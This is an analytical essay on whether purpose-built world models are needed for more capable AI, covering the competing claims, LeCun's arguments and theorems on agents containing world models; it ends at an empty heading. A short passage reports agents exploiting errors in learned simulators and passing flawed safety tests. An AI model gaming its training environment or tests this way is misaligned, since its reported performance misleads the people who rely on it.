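# Are world models necessary for more capable AI, and how should a lab spread its research bets on them?

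## What a world model is and what a lab has to decide

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action. If someone pushes a glass across a table, the glass may slide, tip over or fall off the edge, and a world model of the table assigns a probability to each. Researchers have trained world models since about 1990, at first for small control problems and later for video games, robots and cars. They disagree about whether more capable AI depends on world models. Some think developers must build them on purpose. Others expect general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude and Gemini to learn what they need to know about the world from their training, which is mainly on text, code and images. A lab has to divide its people and computers between these directions before anyone settles the question.

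### An agent and its world

A robot that clears a table after dinner is an agent, meaning anything that takes actions in an environment and receives information back. The table's state at any moment includes the position of every plate, the wine left in each glass, and the fork under the napkin. The robot has no direct access to this state. It receives observations, here camera images and readings from its joints, which leave out a good deal, including the hidden fork. When the robot takes an action, such as closing its gripper, the state changes and a new observation arrives. Engineers call this loop a partially observable Markov decision process. *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), an essay from World Labs, the start-up founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, traces the technical sense of "world model" to this tradition.

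The robot's history is the record of its observations and actions so far. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses the next action from that history and from what someone has asked it to do. In the notation of Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, slightly simplified, the policy and the world model are two conditional probabilities:

policy: π(action | history, goal)

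world model: p(next state | state, action)

The vertical bar means "given". Both are probabilities because the same push doesn't always produce the same slide. Given the last few seconds of video and the instruction to clear the table, the policy might put most of its probability on reaching for the nearest glass. Given a full glass at the table's edge and a fast sideways grab, the world model might give a spill a one-in-three chance.

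The goal is part of the policy but not of the world model. Wine spills the same way whether the owner wants the table cleared or laid, so one world model can serve many goals, while a policy trained only to clear tables is little help in laying them. But a world model does nothing by itself, because another component has to propose actions and score the results. This is why *OpenWorldLib* (2026) includes a reward model (a predictor of how much each step counts towards the goal) in the usual definition.

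A lab can train a policy without a world model. In behaviour cloning, the training program fits the policy to recordings of people doing the task. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions, and the program makes those that led to reward more likely. Both methods are model-free when they don't use a separate predictor of the environment. A cloned policy's small errors can lead it into situations the demonstrators never encountered, where it errs more often. Reinforcement learning on a real robot is slow, and the robot can damage the objects it handles.

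The same recordings can train either thing. Each moment of a recording supplies an action to predict from the history and goal, and a next observation to predict from the history and action. Zhu joins the two with the chain rule of probability:

p(next observation, action | history, goal) = π(action | history, goal) × p(next observation | history, action, goal)

A single network that learns the left-hand side has learned both factors on the right. A policy and a world model are therefore different predictions, but one network can make both, and much of the dispute depends on this.

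### From Dyna to LeCun's proposal

The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. In 1990 Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described Dyna, a program that learned a policy and a world model as separate parts and alternated real steps with hypothetical ones drawn from the model. In a small maze, with 100 hypothetical steps for each real one, Dyna generally found the best route by its fourth trip. Without them, each early trip added only one step to the learned policy. The same year Schmidhuber, in *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, trained one neural network to predict the inputs of a second network, including "pain" and "pleasure" signals, and used the predictions to train the second network as a controller. He already listed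 wrong predictions among the method's difficulties. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) applied the approach to raw images. Its agent had a vision part that compressed each video frame into a short code, a memory part that predicted the next code given the action, and a controller of only 867 parameters. The agent averaged 906 points on a car-racing game that counts as solved at 900. With the memory part cut off it averaged 632, and a larger controller raised that only to 788. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a six-module design for human-level AI with a world model at its centre (Meta AI, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, 2022).

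### Generative, latent and implicit world models

Outside toy problems, nobody can record the full state of the world, so nobody can train directly on p(next state | state, action). Working models replace the state with something else.

A generative world model predicts what the agent will see and hear, such as the next frames of video. Google's Genie 3, for example, generates a scene frame by frame while a user steers through it. For the table robot, such a model would produce a short video of the gripper closing on the glass. World Labs classes Genie 3 as a "renderer" and cautions that such systems do not explicitly represent three-dimensional structure, so a city that looks flawless from the air may look incoherent at street level.

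A latent world model predicts a compact summary of the next image rather than the image itself. An encoder turns the camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent representation, and a predictor estimates the next list from the current one and the action. LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, works this way. Meta AI gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate the other cars but doesn't need to predict the position of each leaf on the roadside trees. An encoder that outputs the same numbers for every image would make the next list perfectly predictable but useless to a robot, so developers must add training terms that force the summary to carry information.

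Genie 3 and a JEPA trained on video are purpose-built world models. Their developers trained them to predict an environment, and other programs can use the predictions for planning, training or testing. An implicit world model is knowledge of how the environment works, contained in a system trained for something else. Most people have a language model in mind.

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given all the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. In pretraining, developers repeatedly adjust the network on internet-scale text to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. They then fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want and apply reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass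 a check. General-purpose models go through the same stages with code and images added.

Although that objective doesn't mention an environment, text is full of actions and their consequences. For example, a sentence about someone knocking over a glass is usually followed by one about mopping up. Zhu points out that if a developer writes out an agent's log as tokens (goal, observation, action, observation and so on), next-token prediction trains a policy wherever the next item is an action and a world model wherever it is an observation. There is some evidence that models do acquire knowledge of an environment from sequences alone. Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on move sequences from the board game Othello, developed an internal representation of the board. However, Othello is a tiny and fully regular world, and a model can produce plausible sequences without correctly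 predicting what an unfamiliar action would do.

### Four uses of a purpose-built model

**Planning before acting.** The robot's software considers several sequences of actions, such as taking the glass by the stem or moving the jug first, and uses the world model to predict the result of each. It picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to a cleared table, carries out only the first action, takes a new observation and plans again. Control engineers call this model predictive control. Replanning at every step limits the damage from prediction errors but requires new computation for each decision.

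**Practising in imagined experience.** The policy acts inside the model and improves using predicted rewards. The computation happens during training, so the finished robot can act at once. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber tried this with a version of the video game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs and survive for 750 time steps on average. Their agent trained only inside a learned imitation of the game, and survived 918 steps there and 1,092 in the real game. The main risk of the method is that the policy learns to exploit the model's errors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that an agent in the imitation game learned to extinguish the fireballs, which the real game does not allow. Improving the model's average accuracy does not solve this, because training pushes the policy towards situations where the model is too optimistic.

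**Testing a policy.** A lab with eight candidate policies for the table robot can use a world model to find the best one without running eight hundred real trials. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes running each policy inside the world model, estimating its success rate, and checking how well these estimates correlate with success rates on real robots. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard for eight policies, using about 100 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip or the equivalent. Eight policies is a small sample. A correct ranking is most of what a lab needs to choose among candidates, but it is not enough to certify safety. Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* gives the example of a car that trains and takes its safety test in the same simulated city. If the simulation makes wet roads too grippy, the car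 learns to drive too fast in rain and still passes the test.

**Pretraining.** A developer can train a network to predict video and then adapt it into a policy. Video is plentiful, while recordings that include a robot's actions are scarce. Each video example also carries more information, since one image can hold hundreds of thousands of pixel values, while a robot arm's action may be only seven numbers. But video without action labels shows only what tends to happen next, averaged over whatever the people in it chose to do, so the network still needs some robot data to connect actions with results. A lab can benefit from this kind of world modelling without ever running the model as a simulator. Fast-WAM, a robot system that Zhu discusses, learns to predict future frames during training but outputs actions directly when it runs, and it performs about as well as systems that generate both.

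A model can be good for one of these purposes and poor for another. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that testing requires correct ranking, planning requires sensitivity to actions and accuracy over long stretches, and practice requires resistance to exploitation. They also find that papers often support claims about decision-making with evidence about how realistic the video looks.

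### A loose term and a practical decision

That mismatch is easier to make because the term "world model" has become so loose. Yu and colleagues count at least six kinds of object now called world models. The survey *World Models* (2026) observes that a video generator that doesn't represent actions may qualify, while a small model that plans well may seem too narrow. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that vision researchers tend to judge a world model by its images and reinforcement learning researchers by whether it improves the agent's performance, which makes their results hard to compare. In November 2026, *WorldFoundry* (2026) still listed the lack of a precise shared definition as a basic obstacle. A budget line for "world models" could therefore pay for a video product, a robot simulator or a pretraining method, and the case for each is different.

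A lab has to decide what share of its researchers and computing power to give to purpose-built world models while general-purpose models keep improving. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) reports that LeCun left Meta to found a world-model company and Li runs another, while investors are committing trillions of dollars to the leading developers of language models. Researchers have also begun trying general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude for controlling robots, the work for which world models had seemed most clearly necessary. A lab whose main bet is elsewhere may still fund world models as a hedge, so that it has another route if that bet fails. It may also want a cheaper way to test robots, which requires no view about what intelligence needs.

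Someone who has to set that share, or judge one that others have set, can proceed in this order:

1. State exactly which claim about the necessity of world models is in dispute.
2. Check what theory can prove about capable agents.
3. Examine whether language models have already learned the relevant knowledge.
4. Find out how well purpose-built models work, and compare systems with and without them on the same tasks.
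5. Work out what the lab would gain if the direction succeeded, and what it would lose by having ignored it.
6. Divide the budget, and compare the division with what other labs and investors have done.
7. Write down in advance which results would lead the lab to raise, cut or end the bet.

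## Separating the different claims that world models are necessary

LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both think human-level AI needs a world model. LeCun concludes that language models are a dead end, but Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that large general-purpose models will certainly be a key component of the finished system, and that the only debate is whether it will need anything else. They can agree that world models are necessary and still recommend different research budgets, because "world models are necessary" has at least four meanings.

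### Four claims and three goals

The containment claim is that any sufficiently capable agent must contain a world model. That model may be implicit, so a system trained only on text could satisfy the claim even if nobody set out to build a predictor. Theorists have proved a version of the claim for agents that can reach many different goals. The claim can also be made true by definition. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) treats language models as a degenerate special case of world models, and by that definition every chatbot already contains one.

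The construction claim is that advanced AI requires a purpose-built world model, so better language models alone would not be enough. The claim's best-known defenders are LeCun, Li and Eric Xing. Xing is president of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, whose Institute of Foundation Models develops a world model called PAN.

The sensory-data claim is that a system can learn what it needs to know about the world only from video, sensors or interaction, not mainly from text. People often confuse it with the construction claim, but either can be true without the other. A developer can add a lot of video to a general-purpose model's training without building a separate predictor. A purpose-built world model can also work in words, and *Agentic World Modeling* mentions text-based simulators of websites and social situations.

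The efficiency claim is the mildest. Other routes may work, but purpose-built world models get there with less data, money or time.

| Claim | What would refute it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | An agent that reaches many unfamiliar goals although neither its behaviour nor its internals encode predictions of its environment | Hassabis, for human-level AI; Dubois, by definition |
| Construction | A system that reaches the goal in question without a predictor trained as such | LeCun, for human-level AI; Li, for spatial intelligence; Xing, for physical skills |
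| Sensory-data | A system trained almost entirely on text that handles new physical problems as well as one trained on video | LeCun, Li and Xing |
| Efficiency | Matched comparisons in which systems without a purpose-built world model do as well at no greater cost | LeCun, in some of his remarks |

Whether each claim holds also depends on the goal. In software and research work, the environment consists largely of text and code, and an agent can run a program to find out what it does. LeCun, quoted in The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, grants that language models are becoming really good at generating code, and denies only that this leads to human-level intelligence. Robots plainly need some sensory data, because the policy has to turn camera images into joint movements. How much they need, and whether they also need a predictor, is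 an open question.

Whether AI needs a world model to reach human-level ability in every area depends largely on which abilities count. Hassabis includes physical skill like that of athletes, so by his definition human-level AI requires anything a robot requires. Someone who counts only work done at a computer can reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

### Bytes of text and bytes of sight

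In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) compared the data used to train a language model with what a child takes in through the eyes by the age of four:

text: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes

A person would need 170,000 years to read the text, yet the child has received over 50 times as much data. LeCun concluded that text is too scarce and too narrow a channel for learning how the world works.

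By September 2025, LeCun's factor of 50 had shrunk to about 1.2. PPC Land reports that his slides for a New York University seminar gave 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes for the child and 0.9 × 10¹⁴ for text. The text total had grown between four and five times, and the child's had shrunk tenfold. A forum post, *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, cites an estimate of the optic nerve's capacity that comes to about 2 megabytes a second for both eyes, a tenth of LeCun's original figure. LeCun accordingly changed his argument in a debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind. The Decoder reports him as saying that the child and the largest language models receive similar amounts of data, but that the child picks up gravity and the permanence of objects within months. His argument is now about how much each learns per byte, which bears on the efficiency claim.

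The more basic objection is that raw bytes are not usable information. At 2 megabytes a second, an hour of looking at a bedroom ceiling produces 7.2 gigabytes, as much data as several thousand novels, and almost all of it repeats the first second. LeCun replies that self-supervised learning, which trains a network to predict hidden parts of the data from the rest, needs redundancy (Le, 2025, *Model Distillation*). He is right that a network could learn nothing from frames that had nothing in common. But if repetition makes video useful, the number of bytes doesn't measure how much there is to learn, and the comparison with text needs another unit.

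Children born blind receive almost none of those visual bytes, yet they grow up able to reason and plan. They do have touch, hearing and their own movement, so their case weakens the argument from byte counts more than the argument for learning from the senses. The comparison also omits the images and video that developers now use to train general-purpose models. In a conversation published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, LeCun says that self-supervised learning has proved much harder from video than from text. I would therefore accept a modest version of the sensory-data claim, that video contains useful knowledge which text lacks.

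### Errors that compound

As a language model writes an answer, each token becomes part of the input for the next. In LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of slides, the argument runs as follows. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of containing no error. For 1,000 tokens, the chance is about one in 23,000. LeCun called such models "doomed" and said the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

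The algebra is correct. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists its assumptions: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. LeCun's slides (2025) state the independence assumption, and *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

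The assumption about repair matters most. Suppose a system on track goes wrong with probability e at each step, and a system that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r. In the long run it is on track r/(e + r) of the time. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1 that is 91 per cent, and the figure is practically the same after 100 steps as after 1,000. After 1,000 steps the system will almost certainly have made mistakes along the way, but users care about whether the final answer is right.

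An outside checker, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, changes the numbers just as much. If a perfect checker inspects the same 1,000-token answer after every 100 tokens, and the system rewrites any stretch that contains an error, each stretch needs 2.7 attempts on average and the whole answer takes about 2,700 tokens. Without the intermediate checks, the system would need about 23,000 complete attempts.

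Miranda proposes fitting both kinds of curve to measured success rates but reports no measurements. Still, the success of long answers already limits the error rates that are consistent with the original formula. If a model gets half of its 10,000-token solutions right, the formula allows an error rate of at most one in 14,000 tokens. Either errors are very rare or systems recover from them, and in both cases long answers can succeed.

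The argument still has some force when nobody can check the work or when a mistake can't be undone, such as a robot breaking a glass. But a purpose-built world model has the same problem when it predicts far ahead, because it also feeds each prediction into the next. *PAN* (2025), the paper on the model from Xing's institute, reports that the output of ordinary video generators can get substantially worse within five to eight such steps. LeCun's 2023 slides also list planning with inaccurate world models as an unsolved problem.

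A related complaint in those slides is that a language model performs a fixed number of computational steps for each token, and so cannot really reason. But the limit applies only to each token, so a model that writes out 5,000 tokens of working before it replies does far more computation than one that replies at once.

### What text leaves out and what planning requires

Text often leaves out physical knowledge that readers already have, such as how hard to grip a wet glass. In his April 2026 slides, *World Models*, LeCun asks why AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear the dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours. His 2023 slides still listed reasoning and maths among the things language models were not good for. He now credits AI with far more ability than he did then, but he has consistently held that it can't clear the dinner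 table.

The contrast is good evidence that systems which excel at text may lack something a robot needs. We can infer little from it about what that is, because a shortage of robot recordings or bad touch sensors would produce the same contrast.

LeCun's argument is about planning. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this is "a very bad way to produce an action". Planning plausibly does require such predictions, since a robot choosing between grabbing a full glass and moving the jug first needs some idea of what each action would lead to. But this doesn't establish that developers must build the predictor separately. When prompted, a language model will predict that a fast sideways grab at a full glass is likely to spill it. Experiments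 are needed to determine whether such predictions are accurate enough for planning.

LeCun's own 2023 design also includes agents that act without making predictions at the time. The planner uses the world model to find the best actions, and these become training examples for a policy that then acts directly. A lab might be able to train an equally good policy from demonstrations or rewards instead. If that took ten times as much data, LeCun would be right that world models make training more efficient, but wrong that they are necessary to build such an agent.

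His remaining argument concerns continuous data. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but no model can list a probability for every possible next frame of video. Even for a small frame of 256 by 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels per value, the number of possible versions has more than 470,000 digits. LeCun therefore wants models that predict an abstract summary, and The Decoder reports that he regards 20 years of attempts at pixel prediction as a failure. Hassabis, by contrast, told Kantrowitz that a system such as Google's video generator Veo, which produces realistic scenes many seconds long, is already a sort of model of the physical world. Such generators draw samples of what might happen without listing every possibility. In any case, LeCun's argument only helps a lab that has already decided to build a world model choose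 between latent and generative ones.

### Li's and Xing's cases

Li calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark" in the November 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*. Li writes that even models trained on both images and text rarely did better than chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, and could not navigate mazes or predict basic physics. Li wants world models that generate consistent scenes, accept many kinds of input and predict the next state when given an action.

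A list of failures from late 2025 is weak support for a claim of necessity, because developers release better general-purpose models every few months. Li's technical reason is stronger. Current models cut their data into one- or two-dimensional sequences, which makes it needlessly hard to count the different chairs in a short video or remember what a room looked like an hour ago. Li thinks architectures with three-dimensional memory may do better. If a general-purpose model reliably counted the chairs and remembered the room, the case for a separate design would be much weaker.

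Some of Li's historical examples prove less than Li intends. Eratosthenes calculated the size of the Earth from a shadow's angle of about 7 degrees, and Li offers this as thinking that text alone cannot capture. But 7 degrees is about a fiftieth of a circle, so the Earth's circumference is about fifty times the distance between the two cities, and one sentence can convey that. Another of Li's examples, pouring coffee into a mug without looking, is much harder to put into words, but it is a robotics problem. The summary of a later conversation, *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026), is limited to robots and says only that training them "may require" a fundamentally different approach.

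Xing compares language models to people who have read about swimming. He thinks written knowledge is valuable but can't by itself produce practical skills, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). The comparison supports learning by interaction, but not necessarily with a world model, since a swimmer who improves by trial and error in the water might be a model-free learner. Watching videos doesn't teach anyone to swim either, yet the version of PAN described in the 2025 paper learned from 8 million pairs of videos and captions. It takes its actions as written instructions, and its developers left most kinds of direct motor control to future work.

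PAN also has a language model at its core. Its developers adapted an existing model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to predict the next state, citing the "information sparsity of raw perceptual data", which resembles critics' objection to LeCun's byte count. They also argue that LeCun's latent models may discard visual details that matter later, and they make PAN reconstruct the video as a check. So Xing defends the construction claim for physical skills while relying on the kind of model that LeCun tells researchers to avoid.

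### Brown and Brooks on doing without

In the debate with LeCun, Brown compared next-token prediction to evolution, in which a simple rule applied at enormous scale produced complicated organisms. Brown's main evidence was that language models solve Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that researchers who examine the models' internal circuits find pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed. Brown saw no sign that the gains from more data and computing power were running out.

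LeCun replied that there are still no robots that can clear the table or fill the dishwasher. Both men may be right. Brown's evidence shows that a system can acquire abilities that aren't part of its training objective, which weakens the construction claim for mathematics and probably for software. But we can infer little from it about whether the same training would teach a robot to handle wet plates. The lack of robots that can do these chores is also no evidence of a limit on what AI can do in mathematics.

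In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued against internal models. He wrote that the world is its own best model because it is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot should look at it often enough instead of maintaining a copy. Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory at MIT, collected empty drink cans from offices. The part that found a can steered the robot into position but sent no message to the arm. The arm began to reach when it sensed that the wheels had stopped.

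Herbert shows that useful physical behaviour can require very little prediction. But sensing reveals only what has already happened, so a robot that relies on it will discover that a glass was too full only after spilling the wine. Brooks's advice therefore works best where sensing is easy and mistakes are reversible. Much software work meets both conditions, because an agent can run the program, read the error message and undo the change.

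### What Hassabis thinks is missing

Hassabis suspects that human-level AI needs one or two more big breakthroughs. He told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that the gaps include continual learning (updating a model from experience after training ends), better memory, more efficient use of context, and long-term reasoning and planning. He called world models essential because they would let a system plan over long periods in the real world and a robot imagine many courses of action before choosing one.

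In October 2026, Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reported that Hassabis now expected human-level AI within two to three years. The unsolved problems it cites from an April interview are continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency. World models are not among them, but a magazine's summary may omit things the interviewee said.

His plan for Gemini is to combine text, images and video in one model. If Google trained that model partly to predict video, and a planner could use its predictions, it would be both a general-purpose model and a purpose-built world model. Its success would be consistent with the construction claim, but it would discredit LeCun's advice, given in a 2025 seminar and quoted by PPC Land, that anyone interested in human-level AI should not work on language models.

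### Answers to different questions

LeCun has made different claims at different times. In April 2026 he called the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". That statement is the construction claim, or close to it. In June he allowed that better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). This is the efficiency claim, which could still be true even if the April statement were refuted.

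LeCun's opponents make the reverse mistake when they cite evidence that a language model has formed an internal picture of a game board as evidence against him. It supports the containment claim, and LeCun can accept it without giving up anything he has said about robots. LeCun and Xing agree that AI needs world models. Their 2026 debate, described in French Tech Journal's *What does it mean for AI to understand the world?*, was about whether a model should have to reconstruct what it observes. A lab that agrees with both men that world models are necessary still has to choose between their designs.

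For the same reason, a lab's view of the construction claim doesn't determine its budget for world models. A company that sells coding agents can spend nothing on purpose-built world models even if it believes robots will never work without them. A robot company that thinks the claim is false can still buy one to make testing cheaper.

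## What can be proved about capable agents and world models

The containment claim is the only one of the four with a mathematical proof. Conant and Ashby made an early attempt in 1970 with the good regulator theorem, arguing that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. But their notion of a model was so loose that a controller that did the same thing in every situation could qualify. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a more definite result in *General agents contain world models*. If an agent does well enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an outsider can calculate the probabilities that govern its environment from its choices alone.

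### The environment, the goals and the agent

The proof applies to a simplified environment with a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent always observes the current state in full, has at least two actions, and can eventually reach any state from any other. In this setting, a world model is a list of estimates of P(next state | state, action), each within some margin of the true value. An agent that only tracks where the glass is doesn't have a world model in this sense, because it doesn't predict where the glass will go.

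The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues build longer goals by putting these in a sequence, and they call the number of sub-goals the depth, n. They also allow either-or goals. In their example, a maintenance robot can succeed either by repairing a machine itself, through a fixed series of steps, or by finding an engineer and raising the alarm. To choose well, the robot has to compare how likely each option is to succeed, and the proof relies on choices of this kind.

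The agent can be any policy that doesn't act at random. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how it was built or trained. They require only that, for every goal of depth n or less,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible policy succeeds)

With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time at any goal that the best possible policy achieves 80 per cent of the time.

### Reading a probability from choices

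Suppose an outsider wants to know the probability P that a glass slides when the table robot nudges it from a certain spot. The outsider gives the robot a goal it can meet in one of two ways over 50 nudges, each starting with the glass on that spot. The robot commits to one option with its first movement. If it raises its arm, it succeeds when the glass slides at most k times, and if it lowers its arm, it succeeds when the glass slides more than k times. The outsider repeats the test for each k from 0 to 50 and notes where the robot's choice switches.

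If P is 0.3, the chance of at most 14 slides in 50 nudges is 45 per cent, and the chance of at most 15 is 57 per cent. The best possible robot therefore chooses "more than k" up to k = 14 and "at most k" from k = 15 onwards. The outsider subtracts a half from the switching point of 15 and divides by 50, which gives an estimate of 0.29. An imperfect robot with δ = 0.1 has to switch at the same place, because a wrong choice at 14 or 15 would reduce its success rate to less than 90 per cent of the best attainable. A robot with δ = 0.3 could switch at 14, 15 or 16, so the estimate would lie between 0.27 and 0.31.

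The outsider can do the same for every combination of state, action and next state. Each nudge adds two sub-goals (getting the glass into position and nudging it, then obtaining the right result) and the opening movement adds one, so 50 nudges make a goal of depth 101. If P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is

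P = 0.5: √(0.5/90) ≈ 0.075

P = 0.01: √(0.0198/90) ≈ 0.015

The second error is smaller, but it is still larger than the probability being estimated. Suppose the glass tips over in one nudge out of a hundred. It will more likely than not stay upright through 50 nudges, so the best possible robot bets that it will never tip over, just as it would if the glass could not tip over. Over 50 trials, the same is true of any event with a probability below about 1.4 per cent per trial. An agent can therefore meet the competence condition without having learned how likely such events are, and for a robot or a car they include most accidents.

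Deeper goals reduce the error, but slowly. To guarantee an estimate within 10% of the true value, the outsider needs goals of depth about 223 when P = 0.5 and about 22,000 when P = 0.01. The ability to pursue deep goals also matters more here than reliability. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 901 gives the same guarantee as the agent with δ = 0.1 at depth 101.

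### An experiment on agents that had a model already

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each of eleven amounts of data, from 500 to 10,000 random steps, then queried them with goals whose maximum depth ranged from 10 to 600. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 for the agents with the least data and the shallowest goals to 0.031 for those with the most data and goals of depth 200 or more.

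Every group of agents failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate probabilities, provided the agents did well on average. This is encouraging because real agents also fail at some goals.

The experiment is much less informative about whether agents need world models, because the agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its training steps and planned with those estimates. A rough calculation suggests that the procedure simply recovered those estimates. After 500 steps, an agent has tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action about five times on average, enough to estimate a probability of 0.2 with a typical error of 0.13. After 10,000 steps, the average is a hundred trials and the typical error is 0.03. With the deepest goals, the errors in the recovered models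 were 0.155 after 500 steps and 0.031 after 10,000. So the experiment shows that an outsider can extract a model, including its mistakes, from the choices of an agent that has one. A test on agents trained by model-free learning would have been more informative.

### Agents with narrower goals

The theorem requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that an outsider may learn nothing about the probabilities from an agent that pursues only what happens immediately after its next action. A robot whose goal is to have the glass upright one step from now must know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It makes the same choice whether its two options work 90 and 80 per cent of the time or 20 and 10 per cent. And if all actions have the same effect, every choice is optimal, whatever that effect is.

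An agent with a single long-term objective falls in between. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) derives how much someone who knows nothing about an environment learns from seeing its optimal policy. For a broad class of rewards, the amount in bits is exactly the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions this is about 46 bits, while a full world model of such an environment has 1,900 independent probabilities. The policy reveals the best action in each state and little else. This is consistent with Brooks's can-collecting robot, which had only one job.

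*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves that an agent competent over a restricted set of tasks must encode a partial world model covering the actions those tasks involve. This is probably the more relevant result for most commercial systems. A coding agent that can handle any request about a company's software must have learned a good deal about how that software behaves, but its competence doesn't imply that it knows about unrelated things, such as how glasses behave.

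### Randomness and hidden states

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely observe everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that randomise, the shortfall δ has to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing. The guarantee is also looser. At depth 101 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error for P = 0.5 rises from 0.075 to about 0.12.

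Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. "At most k slides in 50 nudges" is shorthand for a list of every order in which the slides might come, and the two options together list 2⁵⁰ sequences, or about 10¹⁵. In the new version, the agent chooses between two sequences, such as one slide or several nudges in a row without a slide. If P is 0.3, the agent should prefer three nudges without a slide (34 per cent) to one slide, but prefer one slide to four nudges without a slide (24 per cent). This is an improvement because the agent has to be good at far fewer goals and the error shrinks faster with depth.

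The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so a robot with no working sensors could satisfy its conditions. This is possible because the goals have no time limit. After the opening choice, the robot can move at random until it has nudged the glass 50 times, and it is as likely to succeed as a robot that can see. It only needs to know which option is more likely. Cifuentes points out that such an agent can achieve a goal without realising it, and that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. If the goals referred to what the agent observes instead of the true states, an optimal agent might not need to know the transition probabilities. People usually give robots goals that somebody can check by looking, so this version of the theorem removes less of the original limitation than the paper's title suggests.

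Two other extensions avoid the problem by changing what the outsider recovers. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) assumes that the outsider can reset the environment and question the agent again. If the agent is optimal over enough goals, the outsider can recover a model of what the agent will observe, rather than of the hidden states. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) studies bets about future observations and requires the agent to do well only on average.

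Nayebi's average-case version for fully observed environments gives some theoretical support to Richens and colleagues' experimental findings. However, if an agent has an average shortfall of 10 per cent, the guarantee still allows an average error of 0.1 or more in the recovered probabilities, however deep the goals. Nayebi also shows that when the agent can't observe everything, good bets alone may not be enough to recover the probabilities. A robot that correctly bets on a spill might have estimated the chance at 60 per cent or at 95. To find out which, the outsider must offer it a choice between betting on the spill and entering a lottery with known odds, and vary the odds until it switches.

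### Recoverable and represented

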